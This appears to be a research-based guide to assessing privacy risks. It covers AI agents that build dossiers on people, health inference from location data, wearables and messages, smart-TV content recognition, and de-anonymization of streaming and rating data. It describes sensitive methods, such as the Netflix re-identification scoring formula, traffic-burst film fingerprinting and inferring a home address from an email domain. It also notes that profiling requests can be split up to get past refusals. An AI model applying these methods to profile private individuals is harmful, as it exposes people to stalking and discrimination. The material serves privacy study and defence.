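In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a search can find about people who had agreed to it. Their agent needs a name and enough detail to tell the person from others with the same name. It then writes a dossier from sources that anyone can query online. These included social networks, public registers, commercial databases and services that search data from past leaks, according to a Russian trade press report by Antipov (2026), *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать.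 Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*.

The researchers compared the agent with three private investigators, whom they paid an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual paid databases and AI tools.

| | Questions answered correctly | Average cost of an investigation |
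|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours | 55% | $284 |
| Agent, smaller budget | 55% | $16 |
| Agent, larger budget | 78% | $70 |

At equal accuracy, the agent was about 18 times cheaper than the investigators. Its returns diminished, with the last 23 percentage points costing more than three times as much as the first 55. Antipov reports that the agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had answered.

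With only seven volunteers, one person with an unusually full or empty online record could noticeably change these percentages. The rules also barred the investigators from interviewing anyone, visiting an address or consulting offline records. With more than four hours, they might have found some of the 15 missing answers. The comparison is sound for online research under a deadline, which is the kind of research an attacker could repeat on thousands of people.

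### What 89 people found in their dossiers

The researchers also had the agent write dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire. They rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and about 80% found at least one fact that they thought was extremely hard to discover.

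Some of these facts were not written down anywhere, so the agent had to infer them. One volunteer had taken care never to publish his home address, but the agent worked it out from his family's e-mail domain, which combined an abbreviation of the street with the house number. Another dossier gave overlapping dates for a current and a former relationship. The volunteer called this "quite a correlation and correct" and said it exposed an infidelity he had thought well hidden. A third volunteer had not expected the agent to find the link to a father in the military, because father and child had never mentioned each other publicly. Paleka and colleagues also report that the agent inferred time zones from the records programmers leave when they save changes to code.

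The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce the same dossier. At the investigators' rate, that would cost about $2,160, more than 20 times as much as the agent. But most of the volunteers were presumably not investigators, and they were guessing just after reading something startling about themselves. The comparison with real investigators is better evidence, and it points to a similar ratio.

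In the questionnaire, 27% said the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. The figure might be higher among the people with most to fear. A woman hiding from a violent former husband is unlikely to volunteer for a study that compiles her address, and some of those who never finished the questionnaire may have stopped for similar reasons.

### Errors inside an accurate dossier

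About 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake. This is consistent with the rating of 8.2 out of 10, because long documents can be accurate on the whole and still almost always contain an error. When the researchers examined 20 dossiers in detail, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% were impossible to settle. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, a dossier with about 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one error.

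The agent mistakenly identified a Facebook page for a family's cat as the profile of a volunteer's sister. In another dossier, it wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. Volunteers judged that 13% of the false claims they assessed could cause serious harm, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

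False claims in a dossier cause a harm separate from exposure, and the accuracy of the other claims makes it worse. Suppose a dossier makes 200 claims, six of them false, and an employer checks five at random before trusting it. The chance that all five are true is about 86%. The employer then has good reason to believe the whole document, including the sentence about inflated achievements. Based on the volunteers' ratings, a dossier of that length would contain nearly one seriously harmful false claim on average. The applicant may never learn why they were rejected, and so cannot correct the error.

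Better models will make fewer errors, but readers will also check their output less. Testers should therefore grade each claim in a dossier separately and record how damaging each false one would be, because an average score hides which claims are false and how much harm they could do.

### Planting false clues

If an agent trusts what it finds online, a person might protect herself by posting false information. Paleka and colleagues tried this with one volunteer, using small lies that were easy to reverse. The volunteer thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the birth year and home town on a social media profile, and shifted internship dates on LinkedIn.

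The agent compared these entries with other sources and was not misled. It noted in its dossier that the target was engaging in deliberate, mild obfuscation. Only the girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking, 爱范儿 reports. That is about $5 at the usual price of a dossier.

A test with one volunteer and a few small false details cannot show that decoys never work. If someone had used a false birth year everywhere from the start, an attacker would have no true one to compare it with. But most people who want protection already have years of true records online, many of them posted by relatives, schools and employers. For them, adding a decoy late is also risky, because an attacker who notices it learns that they have something to hide.

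### The argument that it is only public data

Several of the agent's findings do not fit the common defence of profiling, that reading what is already public invades nobody's privacy. Leaked data is available because somebody stole or lost it. The agent inferred an address from an e-mail domain, and no public page stated it. Relatives and friends also publish facts about people who never agreed to it.

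Even where every source is public, the defence overlooks that a collection can reveal a fact that no single item in it contains. The start date of one relationship and the end date of another are each harmless, but together they can reveal an affair. Courts have accepted versions of this aggregation argument. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, because search engines let anyone assemble such items into a picture of a person. American courts have applied the mosaic theory, under which long-term tracking of movements that anyone could have observed counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment. That amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't protect people from a neighbour or an employer.

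Defenders of profiling can argue, largely correctly, that private investigators have always combined public facts and that society tolerated it. One of the researchers behind the Hacker News tests nevertheless called the capability a "large scale invasion of privacy" in CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*.

The case for that description rests on cost, since society tolerated investigators while their fees kept cases few. A fraudster who expects to make $50 from each victim would lose money by paying an investigator $284 but profit by paying an agent $16 for the same data. Commercial interest in such profiling is also growing. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview, a facial recognition company, is testing a tool that goes from a matched face to possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media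 accounts.

The argument from cost applies less to people who were already worth an investigator's fee, such as politicians or the target of a rich and vengeful former husband. Finding facts is also only part of the expense of using them. Blackmailing 10,000 people still requires writing to them, collecting payment and avoiding arrest, although agents may make some of that cheaper too. Lower costs also help people with a decent reason to search, such as a tenant checking a landlord or a reporter tracing the owner of a shell company. Cheaper searches therefore leave ordinary people much more exposed than they were, but the lower cost doesn't determine which searches are wrong.

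When asked whether AI assistants should build profiles of individuals, 42% of the volunteers said the assistants should usually refuse, 14% said they should usually help, and 44% took neither position. Refusals may have limited effect, because an attacker can split the work into summaries, searches and comparisons that each look innocent. Paleka and colleagues want developers to measure how well a model can investigate private individuals before releasing it, as they already do for cyberattacks.

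## Judging what can be inferred about health

Medical records rarely appear on the open web, so anyone curious about a stranger's health usually has to infer it from other information. Much of what they can infer is only a group tendency, and a model can score well by relying on it, just as guessing "male" for every construction worker would usually be right. Heart failure, for instance, mostly affects older people, so a model that can guess ages will seem good at detecting it. To test whether the model can infer anything more about the individual, an assessor should check how well it ranks people of similar age and sex by their likelihood of having the condition.

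### Clinic visits in location data

Location data brokers hold records of which phones have been inside which buildings. *A Health Privacy Check Up*, by the American privacy campaign group EPIC, lists mental health facilities, abortion clinics and addiction treatment centres among the places this data can show a person has visited.

How much a visit reveals about someone's health depends on the type of building and on how long and how often they go. Someone who spends four hours at a dialysis clinic three times a week is very probably a patient, while someone who is there eight hours a day, five days a week, probably works there. One afternoon at a general hospital reveals almost nothing about who is ill. A broker that labels every visitor a patient will mislabel nurses, cleaners and relatives.

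*Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, KFF Health News, October 2026) reports that brokers combine the visits with other data about the same people, infer their illnesses and sell the result to advertisers. PhillyVoice's republished version includes the case of Chris McQueen, a leukaemia patient in San Diego. During routine visits to his oncologist, his phone showed him advertisements for juice cleanses, "natural" cancer treatments and clinics in Mexico that promised recovery with little chemotherapy. The advertisements continued after his treatment ended. Their appearance during his visits suggests that his location prompted them, but his web searches or purchases could also have done so.

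Brokers also sell labels that do not depend on a visit. Mad in America's *Your Mental Health Information Is for Sale* (2023) describes Joanne Kim's research at Duke University, in which brokers offered her lists with titles such as "Anxiety Sufferers". The data on sale included diagnoses and prescriptions, matched to names, addresses and phone numbers. For The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026), consumers asked a major broker for their own files, which covered their weight, their drinking and how likely they were to get a mammogram. A broker could make a fair prediction about mammograms from age and sex alone.

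The US has so far penalised only some of the companies involved. Scaturro and Zenda report that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, has barred one company from selling data on visits to hospitals, dialysis clinics and abortion clinics. The company had collected data from hundreds of millions of Americans' devices. Little stops its competitors from selling such data, although some states are passing their own rules. HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, does not cover most health apps. Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* reports that the FTC has also withdrawn a policy requiring health apps and smart devices to warn users of breaches.

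If brokers were banned from selling the fact that a man visits a dialysis clinic, they might still infer from his shopping that he has kidney disease and sell that conclusion. In testimony to Congress, Sherman (2023) therefore asked for both a ban on selling health and location data and a rule to stop brokers from getting round it by inference.

### Step counts, gait and pulse

Wearable devices offer much better evidence than clinic visits of how accurately health can be inferred, because researchers can compare predictions with what wearers report. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Apple on 15 million weeks of Apple Watch and iPhone records from 161,855 American adults who had volunteered for a study.

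The model uses 27 measures that Apple's software calculates from raw sensor signals, including steps, exercise minutes, heart rate and walking speed. Each week of data becomes a grid with a row for every hour, which the model condenses into a list of 256 numbers. It is trained to give similar lists to two weeks from the same person and different lists to weeks from different people. This training requires no diagnoses, and it pushes the model to learn whatever is stable and distinctive about a person.

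The researchers then used these lists to predict 57 outcomes. Forty-seven were medical conditions, medications and habits that participants had reported in surveys. Eight were states that change over time, such as pregnancy, infection and sleep, and the other two were age and sex. For comparison, they made the same predictions from each person's age, sex, body mass index (BMI) and weekly averages of the 27 measures. They also tried adding a second Apple model, which uses data from the watch's optical pulse sensor. The table gives the AUC for some of the outcomes.

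| Outcome | Simple comparison | Behaviour model | Behaviour and pulse models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.921 |
| Diabetes, from a blood test | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.828 |
| Respiratory infection | 0.632 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| Recent injury | 0.608 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
| Heart failure | 0.824 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Current smoking | 0.777 | 0.843 | 0.881 |
| Depression, ever diagnosed | 0.728 | 0.764 | 0.799 |
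| Asthma | 0.621 | 0.623 | 0.649 |

Steps and gait can reveal health information because illness changes how people move, often for weeks at a time. The measures include step length, walking speed, stair-climbing speed, and the share of each stride spent with both feet on the ground. An injured knee makes a person's walk slower and less even. Pregnancy alters gait and exercise as well as the heart's behaviour, which helps explain why the behaviour and pulse models did better together than either did alone. Hourly records also show when someone is inactive, so the behaviour model could estimate sleep far better than the pulse model, which had only a few readings a day. A phone can supply part of this data without a watch, and phones had recorded steps in 98% of the weeks.

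For most of the surveyed conditions, however, the behaviour model added little to the simple comparison. It did better on 39 of the 47 outcomes, by a median of 0.017, and worse on the other eight. Age accounted for much of the simple comparison's accuracy on heart failure. The comparison scored 0.824 among people of all ages, but only between 0.56 and 0.59 within each of three age groups, not far above chance. The behaviour model scored 0.815 among the oldest third of participants, so its predictions for them drew on more than age. It scored 0.618 among the youngest, but that group included only about 30 people with heart failure, too few for a precise figure.

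The pregnancy result comes from 430 pregnancies, with about 24,000 other women under 50 for comparison. Only about 1% of the test weeks came from pregnancies, so at a false positive rate of 10%, only about 7% of the flagged weeks would be correct, despite an AUC of 0.921. For depression the AUC was lower, but 39% of the participants tested had been diagnosed with it at some point, so about 75% of the flags would be correct at the same false positive rate.

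An attacker who follows one woman for months can do better than these weekly figures suggest, because a real pregnancy should keep raising her score. A false alarm may also persist if something lasting about her is raising the score. The researchers counted every week from nine months before the birth to one month after it, so we can't tell from the overall AUC whether a watch could reveal a pregnancy before the woman had told anyone. Accuracy also varied between groups. For Black participants, the two models together scored 0.713, below the simple comparison's 0.823, although few of the pregnant weeks came from Black women.

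Apple did not release the model. A company with similar records could build its own, since the final training run took 16 hours on eight processors, but such records are much harder to get than the computing power.

### Changes in one person's mood

Erturk and colleagues could learn the signs of illness from large numbers of labelled records. In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM could detect illness without such records. Their system gives phone and wearable data to four agents, one each for sleep, physical activity, movement between places and phone use. Each agent also receives a summary of published research on how its subject relates to depression or anxiety. A fifth agent combines the four accounts, and a sixth estimates how the person would now answer a short questionnaire.

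The system compared two fortnights at least 50 days apart and judged whether the person's symptoms had improved, stayed the same or worsened. It also received the person's earlier questionnaire answers, which a stranger would not normally have.

| Test group | Change judged | Always answering "stable" | OAK-Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 people | Depression | 45% | 56% |
| 124 people | Anxiety | 42% | 45% |
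| 40 students | Depression | 40% | 52% |
| 40 students | Anxiety | 35% | 48% |

In the larger group, the advantage was about 14 more people judged correctly for depression and about four for anxiety, and the anxiety result could easily be luck. Even for depression, the system misclassified 44% of people. Simpler ways of prompting the same LLM did worse on both tasks in this group than always answering "stable". Phone habits contain some information about mood, but an employer who relied on them to decide which member of staff was getting worse would often pick the wrong person.

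### Private messages

Private messages ought to reveal more, because people describe their troubles in them. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (*Seeing Is Not Knowing*, 2026) tested this with 2,409,023 Instagram messages donated by 80 adolescents from a study that had deliberately recruited many young people at risk of suicide. Each participant had completed up to eight questionnaires, each covering the previous month, and the researchers used ten LLMs to predict the answers from that month's messages. They ran the models on their own secure computers, so no outside company received the messages.

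Models have difficulty processing a month of teenage conversation at once, so the researchers first searched for the relevant parts. Searching for phrases a teenager might use, such as a remark about being unable to sleep, worked better than searching for the wording of a questionnaire, and the table shows results for that method. Closeness measures how near the predicted scores were to the real ones, with 100% for an exact match. Correlation measures whether the models gave higher scores to participants whose real scores were higher, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

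| What the questionnaire measured | Closeness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bad experiences with peers, such as blocking or rumours | 91.6% | 0.27 |
| Talking online about mental health | 82.0% | 0.38 |
| Discrimination | 87.2% | 0.31 |
| Support received from friends | 69.4% | −0.22 |
| Problematic internet use | 74.0% | −0.23 |
| Sleep disturbance from social media | 73.9% | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83.3% | −0.14 |
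| Belonging | 76.1% | 0.05 |

Predictions can be close to the real scores without distinguishing one person from another. If five teenagers score 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, a model that predicts 3 every time will be 90% close on average, but its predictions won't show which of them is struggling. Similarly, the predictions for the questionnaire on comparing oneself with others were 83.3% close, but they varied less than half as much as the real scores and tended slightly to rank people in the wrong order.

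The three questionnaires with a clearly positive correlation concern events that can happen in the messages themselves, so evidence of one teenager blocking another or using a slur may appear in the conversation. The highest correlation, 0.38, still accounts for only about 14% of the variation between participants. Some errors came from mixing people up. For example, one model predicted a score of 3.5 for talking about mental health when the participant had reported 0, partly because it confused the participant's troubles with those of friends.

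The other five questionnaires depend more on how participants felt about events or interpreted them. One model predicted a support score of 3.8 because friends had listened and offered help, but the participant had reported 0. Another treated affectionate messages as proof of belonging and gave the maximum score of 7, but the participant had reported 2. A third predicted 0 for problematic use because it found no statement that social media caused anxiety, but the real score was 3.33. Ding and colleagues suggest that a teenager may receive more supportive messages because she needs more help, which would explain why the correlation for support was negative.

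They conclude that better models will not remove this limit, because a feeling that nobody wrote down is not in the data. That is convincing for a lonely teenager who sends cheerful messages. But the correlations might be higher for an attacker with better models or more data. The models tested were freely available ones that had at most a month of text and no access to the content of photographs or videos. A company might also be able to see some of the feelings that people express outside their messages.

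The study is less reassuring about diagnoses, because none of the questionnaires asked whether the participant had a particular illness. A message that mentions a prescription or a suicide attempt would reveal this kind of information without any subtle reading of feelings. Participants wrote only 31.6% of the messages. Nearly 8,000 conversation partners wrote the rest, and their troubles were exposed along with the participants'.

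### Conversations with chatbots

People who seek help from a chatbot often describe feelings that a step count or a friend's message leaves out. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, estimated how much one such conversation exposes. To avoid using real patients, they had one LLM play a user, based on a profile from a national health survey, and told it to keep personal information private by default. A second LLM, GPT-5.4, played the chatbot without seeing the profile. They then gave GPT-5.4 each of the 240 finished conversations and asked it to infer 21 facts about the user, with up to three guesses per fact.

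The model found evidence for about nine facts per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. On average, it recovered 33% of the profile with first guesses and 41% with three. In the worst case, it identified a 43-year-old woman who worked as a medical practitioner, lived with her child, had diagnoses of anxiety and depression, and had received counselling within the past year.

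Exposure was nearly the same for users with low, moderate and serious distress. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more, so keeping a chat short gives little protection.

The accuracy figures need a baseline for each fact. The survey's distress scale, for example, had only three levels, so three guesses were bound to include the right one. With a single guess, GPT-5.4 was right 64.8% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of users at each level.

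Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on transcripts of real counselling sessions. It again found evidence for about nine facts, but different ones.

| Fact | Synthetic chats with evidence | Real sessions with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Severity of depression | 85.8% | 27.4% |
| Age | 47.1% | 87.7% |
| Sex | 25.4% | 85.8% |

The invented users talked too readily about their symptoms and too little about the rest of their lives. GPT-5.4 correctly inferred mental health conditions in 92.5% of the synthetic chats. If evidence appeared only as often as it did in real counselling sessions, and accuracy stayed the same, that figure would fall to about 55%. Age and sex, which help a stranger work out whose conversation it is, would be easier to infer than the synthetic chats suggest. People may also tell a chatbot things they would not tell a counsellor,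 or the reverse, so we can't determine the real rate from either set of conversations.

Even the lower estimate is about one person's condition rather than a tendency among people with similar habits. The chatbot's provider may also hold the user's name and payment details, in which case it does not need to re-identify anyone.

### Harm from a wrong inference

When a health inference is wrong, the person it describes suffers most of the harm. Suppose a woman drives her father to an oncology clinic every week, and a broker labels her a cancer patient. An advertiser that buys the label loses a fraction of a cent if she ignores its ad. She could lose much more if a lender or insurer used the same label.

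KFF Health News' *Profiles For Sale* names insurers among the users of health profiles inferred from purchases, surveys and public records, and The Markup reports that insurers and banks buy personal data. Buying a file does not prove that a company uses it to set prices or refuse applications, since the company may only be looking for customers. In either case, the woman may never learn that the label exists.

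Correcting the label would be difficult even if she discovered it. To prove that she does not have cancer, she might have to show her real medical records to a company that had no right to them. The broker may also have sold the label to several buyers, each with its own copy.

For some conditions, a suspicion is enough to cause harm. A woman whose phone places her at an abortion clinic may have gone there for contraception, or to the dentist next door, but someone who wants to harass her is unlikely to check. A false finding of good health can be just as serious. If a school used a model like those in the Instagram study to decide which pupils needed help, it could pass over the participant who reported no support at all, because the model's data showed her friends being kind to her.

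## Judging what viewing records reveal

Television makers, streaming services and internet providers can each build a record of what a household watches. To judge the risk, an assessor needs to know how outsiders could obtain such a record and what they could learn from it about a person. Researchers have measured how outsiders could obtain these records far better than what they could learn from them.

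### How a television recognises a programme

Most smart televisions contain ACR software. Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024), in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, compare it to Shazam, the app that names a song from a few seconds of sound. It works in four steps:

1. Capture: the television samples its own picture or sound. Samsung's documentation gives an interval of 500 milliseconds, and LG's gives 10.
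2. Fingerprint: software turns each sample into a short code calculated from its content, so the same scene produces a matching code on another set.
3. Match: the television sends the codes in batches to a server, which looks them up in a library of films, programmes, advertisements and live broadcasts.
4. Report: the company adds the title to its record for that television, sorts the household into audience segments and sells advertising aimed at them.

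The company that holds the library can look up what each code stands for, so a record of seemingly meaningless codes is not anonymous. A family video or a spreadsheet on the screen should match nothing in the library, but that protects privacy only if the set sends nothing but codes. Samsung told The Verge that its televisions do not capture or store screenshots or video recordings. However, its privacy policies for Taiwan and Hong Kong state that sets transfer "video snippets or TV tuner information", as the Taiwanese community anoni.net points out in *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026).

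### The 2024 audit of Samsung and LG

Anselmi and colleagues tested Samsung and LG televisions in the UK and California. They ran each set for an hour at a time in six situations, logged in and logged out, with tracking allowed and refused. The traffic was encrypted, so they measured how much of it went to servers with "acr" in their names. The table gives the kilobytes exchanged in UK tests with tracking allowed. The Samsung figures cover only the server that the researchers believed received the fingerprints.

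| What the television was showing | LG | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast through an antenna | 4,760 | 441 |
| Laptop or games console connected by HDMI cable | 4,297 | 205 |
| The maker's own streaming channels | 263 | 9 |
| Netflix or YouTube app | 264 | 9 |
| Screen of a phone or laptop, sent over Wi-Fi | 266 | 30 |
| Home page | 265 | none |

The HDMI figures suggest that a television still reports on viewing when it is used only as a display for another device, but they measure traffic and cannot show which titles the server recognised. In the Netflix and YouTube apps, Anselmi and colleagues found only background traffic. ACR could in principle log a programme from any app, but copyright or agreements with the streaming services may keep television makers from using it in those apps.

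The two countries differed mainly in the makers' own streaming channels, which produced about as much traffic as an antenna broadcast in the US and hardly any in the UK. The researchers suggest that the makers have different agreements with content providers in each country. Privacy law also differs, and the test could not separate the two explanations.

Logging out of the television's account made no noticeable difference, which suggests that the record is tied to the set or the home's internet address. Refusing tracking stopped all contact with the servers in both countries. The researchers changed 11 settings on the LG and six on the Samsung to be thorough, though the viewing information setting alone controls ACR.

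### Opting out in 2026

A larger study found that opting out is less dependable. *Watching the Watchers* (Mammadov, Joshi and colleagues, 2027), available ahead of formal publication, reports 5,943 automated experiments that researchers at Northeastern University ran on 12 televisions. The sets covered eight operating systems, which together run about 95% of American smart televisions. The team played controlled content and looked for servers whose traffic responded to what was on the screen, rather than relying on server names.

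The study again found recognition traffic for antenna broadcasts and HDMI inputs, and almost none for apps such as Netflix, according to The Verge's account of it, which *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* summarises. The effect of opting out depended on the set:

| Television | Related traffic after opting out |
|---|---|
| Samsung | Fell, but continued for antenna, HDMI and Samsung's own streaming |
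| Roku, and a TCL set with Roku's software | Continued on The Roku Channel |
| Vizio | Did not change |
| Most others | Stopped |

Vizio says the traffic was routine diagnostics, not ACR data. The researchers could not rule that out because almost all of the traffic was encrypted. But they had chosen servers that responded to what was on the screen, which diagnostics would not normally do, and only Vizio can supply the evidence needed to support its denial. The Samsung result conflicts with the 2024 audit. The two teams tested different models at different times, and the earlier team could have missed a server without "acr" in its name.

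Samsung, LG and Amazon told The Verge that ACR is off unless the user turns it on, and Roku said the same of its American sets. But in 2024, Anselmi and colleagues described consent as the default choice during setup. A buyer may still agree to ACR while clicking through the screens, so an assessor should check the setting on the actual set. A set with no network connection cannot send any data, whatever its settings.

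The Northeastern team also found that a flaw in Vidaa, an operating system used by Hisense, Toshiba and others, let outsiders receive recognition messages from other people's televisions. In three hours the researchers collected data from more than a million sets. Each message contained an audio fingerprint, the input in use and a permanent identifier that the owner cannot reset. Vidaa has since added a login requirement, but on 4 November 2026 the messages were still unencrypted.

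### Lawsuits over television tracking

The US Federal Trade Commission sued Vizio over automatic content recognition (ACR) in 2017, and the company agreed to clearer disclosures and a way to opt out. The largest recent actions are in Texas, where Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Samsung, LG, Sony, Hisense and TCL in December 2025. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), he accused them of recording what people watched through apps, cable and connected devices without consent and selling the data for advertising. The measurements support the claim about connected devices better than they support any claim about Netflix or YouTube.

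Within days, Texas obtained a temporary order that stopped Hisense from collecting or selling Texans' ACR data. A judge granted a similar order against Samsung on 5 January 2026, soon vacated it because the matter had been set for a hearing, and refused it on 9 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Samsung Defeats Texas' Bid to Halt TV Tech Following Court Error* (2026). An assessor who finds only the 6 January press release from the Office of the Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures Major Win by Stopping Samsung* (2026), would misunderstand the outcome.

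Samsung ended its case on 26 February by agreeing not to collect ACR data without Texans' express consent and to add clear consent screens (Zuberi, *Texas AG, Samsung Reach Agreement on Smart TV Data Collection*, 2026). LG accepted similar terms in a judgment on 11 May (Bloomberg Law, *LG Changes Data Collection Consent to End Texas TV Spy Suit*, 2026), when the cases against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still pending. The agreements concern consent and leave ACR itself legal. In the announcements, the attorney general does not promise the new screens to viewers outside Texas.

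Private plaintiffs have had mixed results. A federal judge in California dismissed more than a dozen claims in a proposed class action against Sony and let two common-law claims proceed, according to Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*. Another proposed class action accuses Amazon of using ACR on Fire TV to sell viewing data, according to Levine's *Amazon Fire TV Privacy Class Action Lawsuit (2026)*. The suit relies on the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which Congress passed after a newspaper printed a Supreme Court nominee's video rentals. Amazon had not answered the claims as of June.

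California also reached a $2.75 million settlement with Disney over allegations that the streaming provider did not apply customers' opt-out requests across all their devices and services, according to Willkie's *California prosecutors reach $2.75 million settlement with Disney for privacy violations* (2026).

### Recognising a film in encrypted traffic

An internet provider or the operator of a hotel's Wi-Fi can sometimes identify a film without any data from the television itself. Streaming services cut each film into segments a few seconds long. The segments differ in size because a car chase needs more data than two people talking in a dim room. The player downloads one segment, pauses and downloads the next, which produces a series of bursts in the network traffic. Encryption hides the picture but not the size of each burst, and a long enough sequence of sizes can be distinctive enough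 to identify the film.

In *Identifying HTTPS-Protected Netflix Videos in Real-Time* (2017), Andrew Reed and Michael Kranch identified encrypted Netflix streams by matching their bursts of traffic against a library of patterns from 42,027 videos. They played 200 random streams for 20 minutes each, and their system identified 99.5% of them, most within two and a half minutes. In *Endangered Privacy* (2025), Martin Björklund and Romaric Duvignau extended such attacks to more than 200,000 videos and reported accuracy above 99%.

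These figures apply when the attacker's library contains the film being watched. An attacker looking for the viewers of one banned documentary has a harder task, because nearly everyone is watching something else. Suppose 100 of a million streams carry the documentary, and the attacker finds 99 of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other streams. The attacker will wrongly flag about 500 streams, so only about 17% of all flagged streams will carry the documentary. Monitoring each stream for longer should remove many false alarms, since two films are unlikely to produce similar bursts for an hour.

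### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix published about 100 million ratings that 480,189 subscribers had given to 17,770 films. It offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its predictions of ratings by 10%. The company replaced names with numbers but kept the film, the rating from one to five stars and the date. It told subscribers they probably could not reliably identify even their own records, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

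Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed how weak that protection was in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008). Their attacker knows roughly what someone thought of a few films and when she rated them, perhaps from conversations at work. A program compares this knowledge with every record in the release and gives each record a score:

score = sum over the known films of *w* × (e^(−*r*/1.5) + e^(−*d*/30))

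Here *r* is the difference in stars and *d* is the difference in days. The weight *w* is 1 ÷ log(number of subscribers who rated the film), so films with fewer ratings count for more. Because the score adds up partial matches, one misremembered film does not rule out the right record. The program selects the top-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores.

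The following invented example shows why rare films matter so much. It assumes 500,000 subscribers who choose films independently of one another.

| Films the attacker knows she rated | Share of subscribers who rated each | Subscribers expected to have rated them all |
|---|---|---|
| Ten popular films | 1 in 2 | 488 |
| One obscure film | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |
| Two obscure films | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |

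Ten popular films narrow the search about as much as one obscure film. Adding a second obscure film reduces the expected number of chance matches to 0.5, so a record that contains both is probably the target's. Real tastes overlap, and fans of one Hungarian documentary may well have seen the other, but the audiences for blockbusters overlap too. In the formula, a film with 500 raters has only twice the weight of one with 250,000. The runner-up rule has a larger effect because hundreds of records match on the popular films, so no single record stands out.

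The attack could single out 99% of the records when the attacker had eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough to single out 68%. Without any dates, the attack could still single out 84% if the attacker got six of eight films right and all were outside the 500 most popular.

These tests took the attacker's knowledge from the released records and added errors to it, so the target was always in the data. In practice, an attacker may not know whether the target's record was released. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore tried to match the released records to public reviews by 50 users of IMDb, a film website. They found the two confident matches mentioned earlier, which scored about 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates. Nobody confirmed the identities, but gaps that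 large are very unlikely to be coincidence.

Netflix awarded the prize in 2009 and planned a second contest whose data would include subscribers' ages, sexes and postcodes. That December, several subscribers sued Netflix under the Video Privacy Protection Act. One was a lesbian mother who had not come out and feared that her viewing records would reveal her sexuality. The Federal Trade Commission also raised concerns, and in March 2010 Netflix settled the suit and cancelled the contest.

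People can reveal the same information without rating anything. Lermen and colleagues showed this by matching Reddit accounts using what their owners wrote about films. A recommendation system trained on ratings can also leak them, a risk that falls under membership inference.

### From titles to traits

Narayanan and Shmatikov also suggested what a matched record might reveal, pointing to ratings of political, religious and gay-themed films. This part of their argument was much weaker than the matching, because a person may watch a film about Jesus out of faith, for a school essay or for some other reason, and the researchers could not ask which.

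Later studies could check their guesses. In *BlurMe* (2012), Udi Weinsberg and colleagues predicted people's gender from their film ratings and were right about 80% of the time on MovieLens, a public collection of ratings. Men make up 72% of the people in that collection, so using the ratings was only about eight percentage points more accurate than always guessing "male".

Advertisements can reveal a person's traits because the advertising platform used data about that person to choose them. An outsider who sees the advertisements, such as the maker of a browser extension, can then infer those traits. Baiyu Chen and colleagues tested this in *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), using more than 435,000 advertisements that 891 Australians had seen on Facebook. LLMs inferred attributes including education, employment and party preference more accurately than guesses based on census figures, a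 stronger baseline than random guessing. They also did at least as well as human judges. However, Facebook selects advertisements using far more than what people watch, so the result does not carry over to a television's viewing log.

There is little evidence about what ACR records reveal. Television makers keep these records to themselves, and the studies above used ratings that people had chosen to publish or advertisements from a social network. None of those studies measured how accurately a television can detect an illness or a failing marriage. To test this, researchers would need ACR records from households that had also answered questions about their lives, and would have to show that the records predict the answers better than age, sex and neighbourhood do. They would also have to establish who was watching, since a living-room television records everyone in the home together. For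 example, a month of programmes about newborn babies could reflect a pregnancy or a visiting grandmother's viewing.

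## Judging what photographs and movement records reveal about location

An assessor needs to test photographs and movement records separately, because an attacker is missing different information in each case. A man who saves his former girlfriend's selfie knows who she is and wants to know where she took it. A firm that buys the movements of an unnamed phone already has its locations, often to within a few metres, and wants to find out who carries it.

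### The clues in a photograph

Phones usually store their coordinates in a hidden part of the picture file called EXIF data. Many social networks delete this data when someone uploads a picture, but a vision-language model can often still infer the location from the scene itself.

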